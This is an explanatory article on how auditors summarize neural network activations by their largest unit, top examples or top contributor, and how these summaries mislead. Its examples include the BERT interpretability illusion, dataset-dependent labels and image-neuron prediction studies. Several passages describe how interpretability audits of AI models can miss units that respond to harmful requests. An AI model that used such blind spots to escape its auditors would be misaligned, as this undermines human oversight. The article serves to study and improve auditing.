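# Winner-take-all summaries of neural network activations and how they mislead auditors

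## How an activation is reduced to one unit, one feature or one example

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study these intermediate lists as well as the output to find out what a network has learned. Auditors, who may be people or AI agents, can use these methods to check whether a model has knowledge, goals or behavior that nobody wanted.

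Lists of activations and contributions are too long to read through, so people summarize them, very often by keeping only the largest item. An auditor reports the unit that was strongest on some input, the handful of inputs that excite a unit most, or the biggest contributor to an answer. Such a winner-take-all summary is short and easy to check by eye, but it can badly misrepresent what it summarizes. The reasons are mostly arithmetic and show up in very small made-up examples.

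### Activations, neurons, directions and features

An activation is the list of numbers that part of a network produces for a given input. The word can also mean a single number in that list. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces activations for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks read from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their output to it.

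A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. In the simplest design, the block multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a fixed function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the neurons' activations. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares neurons with the coordinates of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. One could scramble an embedding's coordinates with an invertible matrix and undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights, and the model would behave identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of an embedding to mean anything. Scrambling the neurons inside an MLP block would generally change the model's behavior, because the block applies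 the curve to each number separately. The paper calls the coordinates there a privileged basis. This is a reason to hope that single neurons are meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's numbers, treated as one unit. If the layer's activation is $h$ and the weights are $w$, the direction's activation is the sum of the products, $w \cdot h$. A neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A common example of a more general direction is the "gender" direction in word embeddings, which researchers get by subtracting the embedding for "man" from the embedding for "woman".

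A feature is one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the result as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. For most features on most inputs, $f_i(h)$ is zero. The SAE computes $f_i(h)$ by taking a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, adding an offset and setting negative values to zero, so in practice a feature is a direction with a threshold. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes SAE features as learned approximations of the model, whereas neurons are part of it. This matters for audits because a feature can fail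 to activate on inputs that fit its label, even when the label is a good one.

We use "unit" for neurons, directions and features, which all give one number per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any function that turns an input into a single number as a unit. Below, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$.

### Why auditors summarize

Tian and colleagues tested dictionaries with up to a million features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used a corpus of 10 billion tokens as the reference for how strongly a neuron can fire. A million units on 10 billion tokens would produce $10^{16}$ activations, and a person reading one per second would need about 300 million years to read them all.

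Faster reading would not be enough either. Bricken and colleagues point out that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with model size, and they see no way to search or list it unless researchers can split it into parts that can be understood separately. This is the argument for working with units. But an auditor with hundreds of thousands of units still has to decide which to look at, and needs a short description of each to do so.

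Current accounts of what a unit does rely heavily on the inputs that activate it most. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to look for neurons that detect harmful text, steer a model or expose hidden behavior. They based the selection on the passages on which each neuron was most active, automated labels, and a readout of what each neuron adds to the model's output.

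### Three reductions

The top unit for an input is

$$i^*(x) = \arg\max_i \; a_i(x)$$

where "arg max" means the choice that makes the quantity largest. An auditor uses this to answer the question "what was the model representing here?" with a single name. The comparison makes sense only if the units share a scale. A neuron that sits near 5 on every input, among neurons that rarely pass 3, wins every time, and the auditor learns nothing about the input from its victory.

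The top example for a unit is

$$x^*(i) = \arg\max_{x \in D} \; a_i(x)$$

where $D$ is a dataset. People usually take the best ten or twenty inputs rather than one, and write a label, a short description of what the unit responds to, from what these top examples have in common. The search can return only what $D$ contains.

The top contributor to an output is

$$c^*(x) = \arg\max_i \; a_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

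where $m$ is some number computed from the output, and the derivative is the rate at which $m$ changes as the unit's activation changes. The product is a simple attribution, a score for how much each unit contributed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use more careful versions of the same idea. In one of their tasks the input is "The parents" and $m$ is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". When they have a contrasting input, here "The parent", they multiply by the change in activation between the two inputs instead of by the activation itself. They then keep the $k$ units with the highest scores, and setting $k$ to 1 gives the formula above.

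The most active unit may not be the largest contributor. A unit with activation 5 and a derivative of 0.1 contributes 0.5, while a unit with activation 2 and a derivative of 1 contributes 2.

### An illustration with one input and ten units

Suppose ten units have activations of 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 on some input. The activations add up to 32, so the top unit accounts for 16% of the total. Squaring the values gives more weight to large ones, but the top unit still accounts for only 25 of the 112 total, or 22%. By either measure, roughly four fifths of the activation is in the other nine units.

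The participation ratio puts a number on how widely an activation is spread:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^4}$$

The ratio is 1 if only one unit is active and 10 if ten units are equally active. Here it is $112^2 / 1684$, or about 7.4, so the list is about as spread out as one with seven or eight equal units. On an input where one unit is at 9 and the other nine are at 1, the ratio is about 1.2 and the winner has 90% of the squared length, so naming it is a fair summary. The argmax gives one unit's name in both cases, so an auditor who sees only that name cannot tell them apart.

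A small change in the activation can also change which unit is on top. Suppose the first unit falls from 5 to 4.49 and one of the units at 4 rises to 4.51. That second unit is now the largest, but the total is still 32, the participation ratio has moved only from 7.4 to 7.7, and the cosine similarity between the old and new lists is 0.998 (1 would mean that they point the same way). If the two units are labelled "legal contracts" and "threats", the audit's one-line finding changes completely even though the network's state has hardly changed.

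How much an auditor loses by reporting only the most active unit depends on how the network encodes information. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses toy codes for colored shapes that Thorpe published in 1989. A local code has one neuron for every combination, such as "red circle", so the top unit fully identifies the object. A compositional code has a neuron for each color and a neuron for each shape, so a red circle activates two neurons, and reporting one loses either the color or the shape. A dense code identifies each object by a pattern of neurons that are on or off, so four neurons can distinguish sixteen objects. If the code uses all sixteen patterns, each neuron is on for eight of them, and reporting one active neuron leaves eight possible objects.

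Real language models are far from the local code. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They reasonably count this as evidence that neurons are sparse. But inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this still left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer on each token. inneratom-ai also found that, for the same allowed increase in loss, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A model may therefore be able to do without most of its neurons on a given token and still need far more than the strongest one.

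### An illustration with one unit and ten million tokens

Suppose we hold the unit fixed and vary the input across a dataset of 10 million tokens, in which concept A appears 100 times and concept B appears 10,000 times. The unit's activations follow bell curves centered at about 9 on A and about 4 on B, each with a standard deviation of 1, and are zero on everything else.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
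|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 100 | 10,000 |
| Typical activation | 9 | 4 |
| Places in the top 20 examples | 20 | 0 |
| Share of all firings | 1% | 99% |
| Share of total activation | 2% | 98% |
| Share of firings above half the maximum | 20% | 80% |

The strongest of a hundred A tokens will be near 11.5 and the twentieth strongest near 9.8, while the strongest of 10,000 B tokens will reach only about 7.9. The top 20 examples will therefore almost always all be A, and anyone labeling the unit from them will write "A". Asking for more examples helps little, because the first B token appears only around rank 90.

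The last row of the table may be the most surprising. Only 4% of the 10,000 B tokens reach half the maximum (about 5.75), but that is still 400 tokens, compared with 100 for A. A rare concept can produce the highest activation while a common one produces most of the strong activations.

Sampling firings at random has the opposite fault. Twenty random firings would contain no A token about 82% of the time, so the auditor would write "B" and never learn that the unit responds much more strongly to something else.

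### Coverage, sensitivity and causal share

Suppose A is a request for help building a weapon, B is ordinary chemistry homework, and an auditor has labeled the unit "weapon requests" based on its top examples. The label can fail in different ways, each leading to a different mistake.

Coverage is the share of a unit's firings that its label fits. Here it is 100 out of 10,100, or 1%. Low coverage causes false alarms. If the auditor flags every conversation in which the unit fires, about 99 in 100 flagged conversations will be about homework. With a threshold of half the maximum, 80% of the flags are still wrong. A threshold of 8 works well, catching about 84 of the A tokens and less than one B token on average. The label from the top examples was correct for one range of activations but was wrongly applied to the whole unit.

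Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the label that make the unit fire. In the example so far, it is 100%. If we add 300 more weapon requests, worded differently, on which the unit does not fire, sensitivity drops to 25%. The top examples do not change, because inputs on which the unit does not fire never appear among them. Low sensitivity can falsely reassure an auditor, who sees no firing and concludes that there was no such request. Tian and colleagues define sensitivity for SAE features as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. They give a similar case, in which looking at the text that activates a "harmful request" feature cannot establish that the feature activates on all harmful requests.

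Causal share is how much of a unit's effect on the model's output comes from its strongest firings, and activations alone do not determine it. Shone and Dunlap describe an MLP neuron as adding its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. If everything later in the network responded in proportion, the A firings would account for 2% of this unit's effect and the top 20 examples for about 0.5%. If later layers did not respond to activations below 8, the A firings would account for more than 99%. The table above would be the same either way. To find out which is true, someone has to ablate the unit (switch it off or fix its value) on strong and weak firings separately and measure the change in output. Without this test, an auditor who assumes that the strongest firings matter most can misjudge what drives the model's behavior, in this case by treating a homework unit as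 a weapons unit.

A unit's "strongest" activations can include far more than its top 20 examples. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation, or below the 3rd on the negative side. Even if this holds for the unit in the illustration, it would not justify reading only the top 20 if the percentiles are taken over all tokens. The unit fires on about 0.1% of tokens, so all of its responses to A and B would be above the 97th percentile.

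Researchers call these quantities precision and recall, but they disagree about which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the unit, so for them recall is the probability that the concept is present given that the unit is active (coverage), and precision is the probability that the unit is active given that the concept is present (sensitivity). In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) train small classifiers that use one or a few neurons to predict whether a concept is present, so for them precision corresponds to coverage and recall to sensitivity. With the 300 missed requests included, the "weapon requests" label has a recall of 1% and a precision of 25% under Oikarinen and colleagues' convention, and the two figures swap under the other.

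Oikarinen and colleagues also show why neither number is enough alone. They imagine six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the three pets. The label "animal" has perfect coverage, since every firing is on an animal, but its sensitivity is 50%. The label "dog" has perfect sensitivity but 67% coverage. Only "pet" scores 100% on both. Oikarinen and colleagues think perhaps the most common test of a label is to have raters look at a unit's top examples and judge whether the label fits. This test measures only coverage, and only among the top examples, so "animal" would pass.

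### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

If A and B are unrelated, the unit in the second illustration is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Neuroscientists usually call this property mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). The word "apparently" matters because, as Gurnee and colleagues concede, the difference between one concept and a combination of related ones can be subtle. Tigges and colleagues add that responses may look unrelated until one sees what computation they serve.

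The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks that had to store five made-up concepts in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important concepts when all five appeared often, but when the concepts were rare, they stored more of them along directions that were no longer at right angles.

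When one concept is active, interference makes others look slightly active too. This is a reasonable argument for reading only the strongest activations, since the weak ones may be interference. But a concept that lies along a direction may involve many neurons, none of which represents it alone, which is a reason not to read only the strongest neuron.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network predicts that context's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln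 2$, or about 0.7. Training favors the lower loss, so the neuron comes to fire in two unrelated contexts.

### Early history

Researchers doubted that units could be interpreted one at a time long before they began inspecting modern networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted local representations, which use one element for each thing represented, with distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern over many elements and each element takes part in many patterns. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the hypothesis that a single unit has meaning in the way a word does, and placed concepts at the level of patterns instead. In the 2010s, however, single units seemed easier to interpret than this theory suggested. Researchers collected the images that most activated a neuron and often found one recognizable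 thing in them, and Tigges and colleagues list papers, beginning in 2012, that found neurons closely aligned with familiar concepts. By 2015 researchers were paying crowdworkers to judge whether a label fitted a neuron's top images.

Polysemantic neurons complicated this picture. The best-known one, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Gurnee and colleagues saw heavily mixed neurons in the early layers of language models, but apparently dedicated ones, for instance for Python code, in the middle layers. Even so, by 2023 much of the field had turned from neurons to learned dictionaries. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,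 and Bricken and colleagues both proposed SAEs as the remedy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, mention two further reasons for the move. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Superposition remains a mainstream account, and Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see ample evidence for it. However, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early examples, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it only in the residual stream.

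## A BERT neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that the pattern in a unit's top examples often changes from one dataset to another. It also found that random directions have top examples about as readable as those of neurons, which is the bigger problem for anyone who relies on such lists.

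### Neuron 221

BERT adds a special token to the start of each input, and its final layer produces 768 numbers for that token, which people often use as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of the 768 coordinates a neuron, although none is a hidden unit of an MLP block. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora, including Quora questions, Wikipedia passages and novels. For each neuron they studied, they took the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most.

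In the Quora questions, the top ten sentences for neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. An auditor who saw only this list would have labeled the neuron "song meanings", probably with confidence. In the Wikipedia passages, the top ten described historical events with dates, and in the novels they followed a third pattern. Each list is coherent, so an auditor who saw only one would have no reason to suspect the other two patterns.

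Since a single neuron could be a fluke, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each of many sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets were top examples and which were random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
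| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. If a neuron has a pattern in 80% of its sets, and only one pattern in each, it would show about 3.2 patterns over the four corpora, counting repeats. So some patterns recurred, but a label from one corpus did not reliably describe the neuron in another.

### Why the random-direction result is the most damaging

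An auditor could cope with a neuron that had several meanings by checking more corpora and writing a longer label, but the random directions raise doubts about the method itself. Their lists of top examples were as readable as the neurons' lists, yet nobody thinks that BERT uses a direction whose weights a researcher drew at random. A readable list therefore doesn't show by itself that the network uses a unit to represent something.

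Suppose an auditor finds a clear pattern in a set of sentences that was equally likely, beforehand, to come from a neuron or from a random direction. At the rates in the table, the chance that it came from a neuron is 49%, so the pattern doesn't help the auditor tell which. If the alternative is ten random sentences instead, the chance is 85%. The patterns are therefore mostly real, not imagined by the annotators, but they aren't evidence that the neuron is special.

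Because the samples are small, the data are compatible with neurons doing anywhere from about 22 percentage points worse than random directions to about 19 points better, if the sets are treated as independent. Even if the true rates were 89% for neurons and 70% for random directions, a pattern would be weak evidence, raising the auditor's even odds to only 56%.

An untrained network, like a random direction, can serve as a random baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized networks.

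### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes for the illusion. One is that each dataset is idiosyncratic. Quora questions, encyclopedia passages and sentences from novels are all narrow samples of English, and each fills only part of BERT's embedding space (the space of all possible lists of 768 numbers). The sentences that activate a neuron most in one dataset therefore need not resemble those that activate it most in another.

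Another possible explanation is that sentences with similar meanings tend to form clusters in the embedding space. The sentences farthest along any given direction will then often come from the same cluster, which would explain why random directions do so well.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how these two causes combine. Suppose a unit measures a sentence's horizontal position. In the Quora corpus, questions about song meanings cluster around (5, 2), and in the Wikipedia corpus, dated events cluster around (5, −3). Everything else in both corpora has a horizontal position below 3. The unit's top examples are therefore all about songs in one corpus and all about dated events in the other, with an activation near 5 in both. Yet the clusters are 5 apart, and the model could easily separate them by vertical position. The unit measures position along a line, not a concept that covers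 both songs and dated events, and each corpus happens to have a different cluster at the far end.

Some sentences also seem to be extreme in many directions at once. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 1% of the sentences accounted for 48% of the top activations. The same sentences must therefore recur in the lists for different units, so an auditor reading one of these lists may learn more about the corpus's outliers than about the unit.

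The last cause is annotator error. People find patterns in noise, as the 14% for random sentences shows, and the annotators also differed from one another. But the figure for neurons was 80%, so this can only be a small part of the explanation. Annotators could also make the opposite error and describe two lists so narrowly that they miss something the lists share, which the experiment cannot rule out for any particular neuron.

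*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a later paper about a different interpretability illusion, attributes the conflicting labels to "subtle polysemanticity" rather than geometry. If neuron 221 is polysemantic in the ordinary sense, it has a limited number of meanings, and an auditor who keeps adding corpora will eventually stop finding new ones. If its labels come from whichever cluster lies farthest out, every new kind of text can bring a new label. An average of 2.5 patterns over four corpora is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. The random directions fit the geometric explanation more naturally, but they don't rule out polysemanticity, because a random direction overlaps slightly with every concept that the model stores as a direction and so would be polysemantic too.

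### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept that a neuron's label might correctly describe, based on how much of the embedding space each kind covers.

A global concept has a direction along which sentences express the concept more and more, whatever corpus they come from. This is what most people mean when they say that a unit "represents" something. A dataset-level concept has a direction that does this within one corpus but not in others. A local concept is just a cluster of similar sentences. A direction can have such a cluster at its far end even if sentences don't gradually express the concept more along the way. Similarly, the easternmost houses in a town may all be on one street, even though houses don't generally become more like those on that street as one goes east.

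All three kinds of concept look the same in a list of ten top examples. To tell them apart, an auditor has to check lower activations and other corpora. If "song meanings" is a local concept, Quora questions with moderately high activations will have nothing to do with songs. If it is a dataset-level concept, those questions will still be somewhat song-like, but the label will not hold on Wikipedia. If it is a global concept, the label will hold both at moderately high activations and on Wikipedia.

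Bolukbasi and colleagues automated this check by looking for tokens whose frequency steadily rises or falls as the activation increases. They found such a relation in a single corpus in about 27% of cases, but in all four corpora in only 1.9%. They took this as tentative evidence that BERT has some global concepts. The test may undercount them, because a concept like "asking what something means" can be expressed in many different words, none of which has to become steadily more common.

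### How far the result reaches

The biggest limitation is that Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of BERT's hidden state. As in a word embedding, nothing favors the individual coordinates of a hidden state, so they should be no easier to interpret than random directions, and the result of 80% against 82% is unsurprising. This argument holds only approximately for BERT, which rescales each coordinate separately when it normalizes its activations. The hidden units of an MLP block, which Tigges and colleagues call neurons, do have a privileged basis. They could be clearly easier to interpret than random directions even if BERT's coordinates are not, so the 80% against 82% comparison, the most damaging result in the 2021 paper, is also the least safe to generalize to MLP neurons.

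The choice of vector may also matter. In training, BERT used the special token's final activation to judge whether one passage followed another, so there is little reason to expect that vector to separate concepts cleanly. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and saw similar results, but these were still hidden-state coordinates in a small model from 2018. The paper remains influential despite these limits, and Shone and Dunlap cite it among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons, including MLP neurons, which it did not test.

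The dependence on datasets extends to more conventional neurons. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied an image classifier that recognizes scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They labeled 123 neurons in its second-to-last layer twice, using two collections of pictures in which people had marked the objects. For each candidate concept, the automatic labeling method divides the area where the neuron is active and the object is present by the area where at least one of these is true, then keeps the concept with the highest score. About half of the neurons (60 by one count, 69 by another) received very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

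Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether these neurons were polysemantic. Only 7 of the 69 neurons with conflicting labels passed the method's overlap threshold of 0.04 for both concepts, which suggests that most of the 69 do not respond strongly to two things. The scores suggest instead that the labels conflict because they fit poorly. Neuron 239 had an overlap of 0.069 with pool tables and 0.171 with horses, where 1 would be a perfect match. The method always picks the highest-scoring concept, even when its score is low, and the candidates depend on what is in the pictures. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

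Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labeling units with data that resemble the model's training data. This is sensible, but neuron 221 shows that it may not be enough. BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of novels, and the neuron's top examples followed different patterns in the two.

Another remedy is to search a mixed corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies MLP neurons that promote a particular next token, and argues that these may escape the illusion because such a neuron should do the same job in any context. The paper also drew its top examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each group of examples contained text from at least two of them. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Pooling would then hide the problem, because the corpus with the highest activations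 would fill the whole list. For instance, the top ten examples from all four corpora combined might not have revealed that neuron 221 has different meanings, though the top ten from each corpus would have.

Statistical checks on the labels have a similar limitation. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proposes relabeling a unit on many resampled versions of a dataset. For their experiments, Yan and colleagues drew 100 versions, picking images from the original at random with replacement, and kept the smallest group of most frequent labels that accounted for at least 95 of the 100 results. An auditor then gets a set of candidates instead of a single winner, and can see when the choice between them was close. But the guarantees assume that the original dataset is a random sample of the inputs the auditor cares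 about. Resampling the Quora questions a hundred times could make "song meanings" look very stable, and the samples would never include a dated event from Wikipedia.

Yan and colleagues also show that rare concepts need far more data. For one common score, which measures how well a unit's activation separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, the error bound shrinks in proportion to

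$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\rho$ is the share that contain the concept. An auditor needs about 48 times as many inputs to get the same bound for a concept that appears in 0.1% of them as for one that appears in 5%. If $\rho$ is zero, no amount of data is enough.

### When the corpus lacks the dangerous inputs

The issue came up again in November 2026, after Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues argued that neurons in recent models are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that the strength of such findings depends on which prompts and documents they come from. testingthewaters reasoned that people want to look inside models because they do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in unfamiliar situations, so a good account of a neuron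 has to predict what happens there. An account that works only on ordinary text might add little to what an auditor could learn by reading the prompt.

testingthewaters therefore asks what was in Tigges and colleagues' dataset, and lists five kinds of text to try:

- prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens and sequences that provoke strange behavior
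- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize in later training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

The post is a request for tests and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that neuron labels fail on any of these. The labels might well pass. But the list is well chosen, since several items are just what an auditor worries about and may be scarce in an ordinary text corpus.

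The unit in the earlier illustration fires at about 9 on weapon requests and at about 4 on chemistry homework. If the corpus contains no weapon requests, all of the unit's top examples are homework, and the auditor labels it "chemistry homework". This label passes every check the auditor can run on the corpus, with 100% coverage and 100% sensitivity, so the auditor dismisses the one unit that reacts most strongly to weapon requests. A larger sample of ordinary text may not help much. If one document in a million contains such a request, a random sample of 100,000 documents has only about a 10% chance of including any.

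Auditors can also write inputs instead of searching for them. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in their corpus of 10 billion tokens, so even a corpus that large does not show how strongly a neuron can fire. However, the agents worked from a description of the neuron, so this method seems better suited to finding stronger cases of a known concept than to discovering one that nobody suspected.

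*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim research report, compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of a small chat model, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One learned from the Pile, which the report treats as web text, and the other from chat conversations. The chat SAE had a feature whose top examples were fairly clearly the ends of harmful requests. The web-text SAE had no equally clean feature, and its closest match seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. One chat SAE feature approximated the direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions in this model, and the web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate it better.

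The likely reason is that harmful instructions are much rarer in web text than harmful subject matter, so an SAE with about 32,000 features gains little by using one for them. Here the corpus determined which features existed, not just how an auditor would label them, so relabeling the web-text SAE's features on better data would not have supplied the missing one. The evidence comes from one small model with one SAE per dataset, and a much larger dictionary might have found the feature in web text as well. Still, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, since an SAE trained on the base model with chat data captured the direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

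## Image neurons: what the top pictures leave out

The annotators in the BERT study judged whether ten sentences had something in common. A harder test is whether someone who has studied a unit's top examples can predict how it will respond to a new input. Researchers have run this test on image models, where people can take in a set of examples at a glance. People did very well when the new pictures came from the extremes of the unit's range, and much worse when the pictures were only slightly less extreme.

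### Dataset pictures and synthetic pictures

Most units in these studies come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. The filter's outputs form a grid of numbers called a channel. Researchers usually average the grid and treat the channel as one unit.

One common way to read such a unit is from its top examples in a large photo collection, such as ImageNet. The other common way is feature visualization, in which a program makes a picture to order. It starts from random noise and repeatedly nudges every pixel in whichever direction raises the unit's activation. The search therefore covers all possible pictures, not just those in a dataset:

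$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; \left[\,a_i(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\right]$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural-looking images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without a constraint like this, the result tends to look like noise.

Supporters argue that synthetic pictures separate features that occur together in photographs. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a unit's top photographs may not show which of the two it responds to, whereas a synthetic picture might contain only eyes. However, the penalty used to make synthetic pictures look more natural also shapes them, so some of what a viewer recognizes may come from the penalty rather than the unit. Both methods can also miss anything that activates a unit to only, say, 70% of its maximum.

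### Whether people can predict a unit's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict what excites units in InceptionV1. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that excited it strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Ten people who knew such networks were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

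Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline, so they were surprised that participants did better with them than with synthetic pictures. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than laypeople. Participants who saw only one exciting picture, instead of nine of each kind, were right 73% of the time with photographs and about 65% with synthetic pictures.

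These figures come from a deliberately easy test. Out of 50,000 photographs, one test picture was always among the 110 that excited the unit most, and the other was among the 20 that excited it least. The participants showed only that they could recognize another extreme picture, which falls far short of understanding the unit.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether people knew what in a picture excited a unit (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two versions, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which version would excite the unit more. They were right 60% of the time with no examples and 66–68% of the time with examples, whether these were photographs, synthetic pictures or a mixture. Always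 picking the version in which the main object was easier to see, without considering the unit, was right 63% of the time. The examples helped very little, although the task may understate what people knew, because a square of fixed size cannot neatly cover the part that matters.

Two years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the original test on 767 units from nine models, with more than 1,900 crowdworkers (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023). With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80% across the models, and neither larger models nor larger training sets raised it. The most worrying result for auditors came when they retested two of the models with the same examples but took the test pictures from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs,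 and nearly to chance when they were synthetic pictures.

A picture at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of pictures do, so even the harder test used strong responses. The easy test was also a poor guide to which units people understood, because their scores on it had little relation to how much those scores fell on the harder test.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the less extreme pictures belonged to a separate cluster of activations, which people could not have learned about from the examples. They found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak, so they considered the harder test fair. But pictures at different activation levels can show different things even when the distribution has only one peak.

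### How much of a neuron's effect the top pictures cover

How much this matters depends on how much a unit's weaker responses affect the model's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured their effect in ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They call each channel a neuron. They ablated one neuron at a time by setting it to zero, and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 photographs. The neuron's impact on a picture, $I(x)$, is the average of the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total accuracy or loss.

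They then ranked the pictures by the neuron's activation and calculated how much of its impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

If every picture mattered equally, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages over neurons were as follows.

| Top pictures | Share of all pictures | Share of impact, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
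|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.32% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

MILAN, an automatic labeling method, uses a neuron's top 15 pictures. Their causal share is about a quarter of one percent of the neuron's effect. Each matters about nine times as much as an average picture, but there are 49,985 others. Tigges and colleagues report the opposite pattern for neurons in language models.

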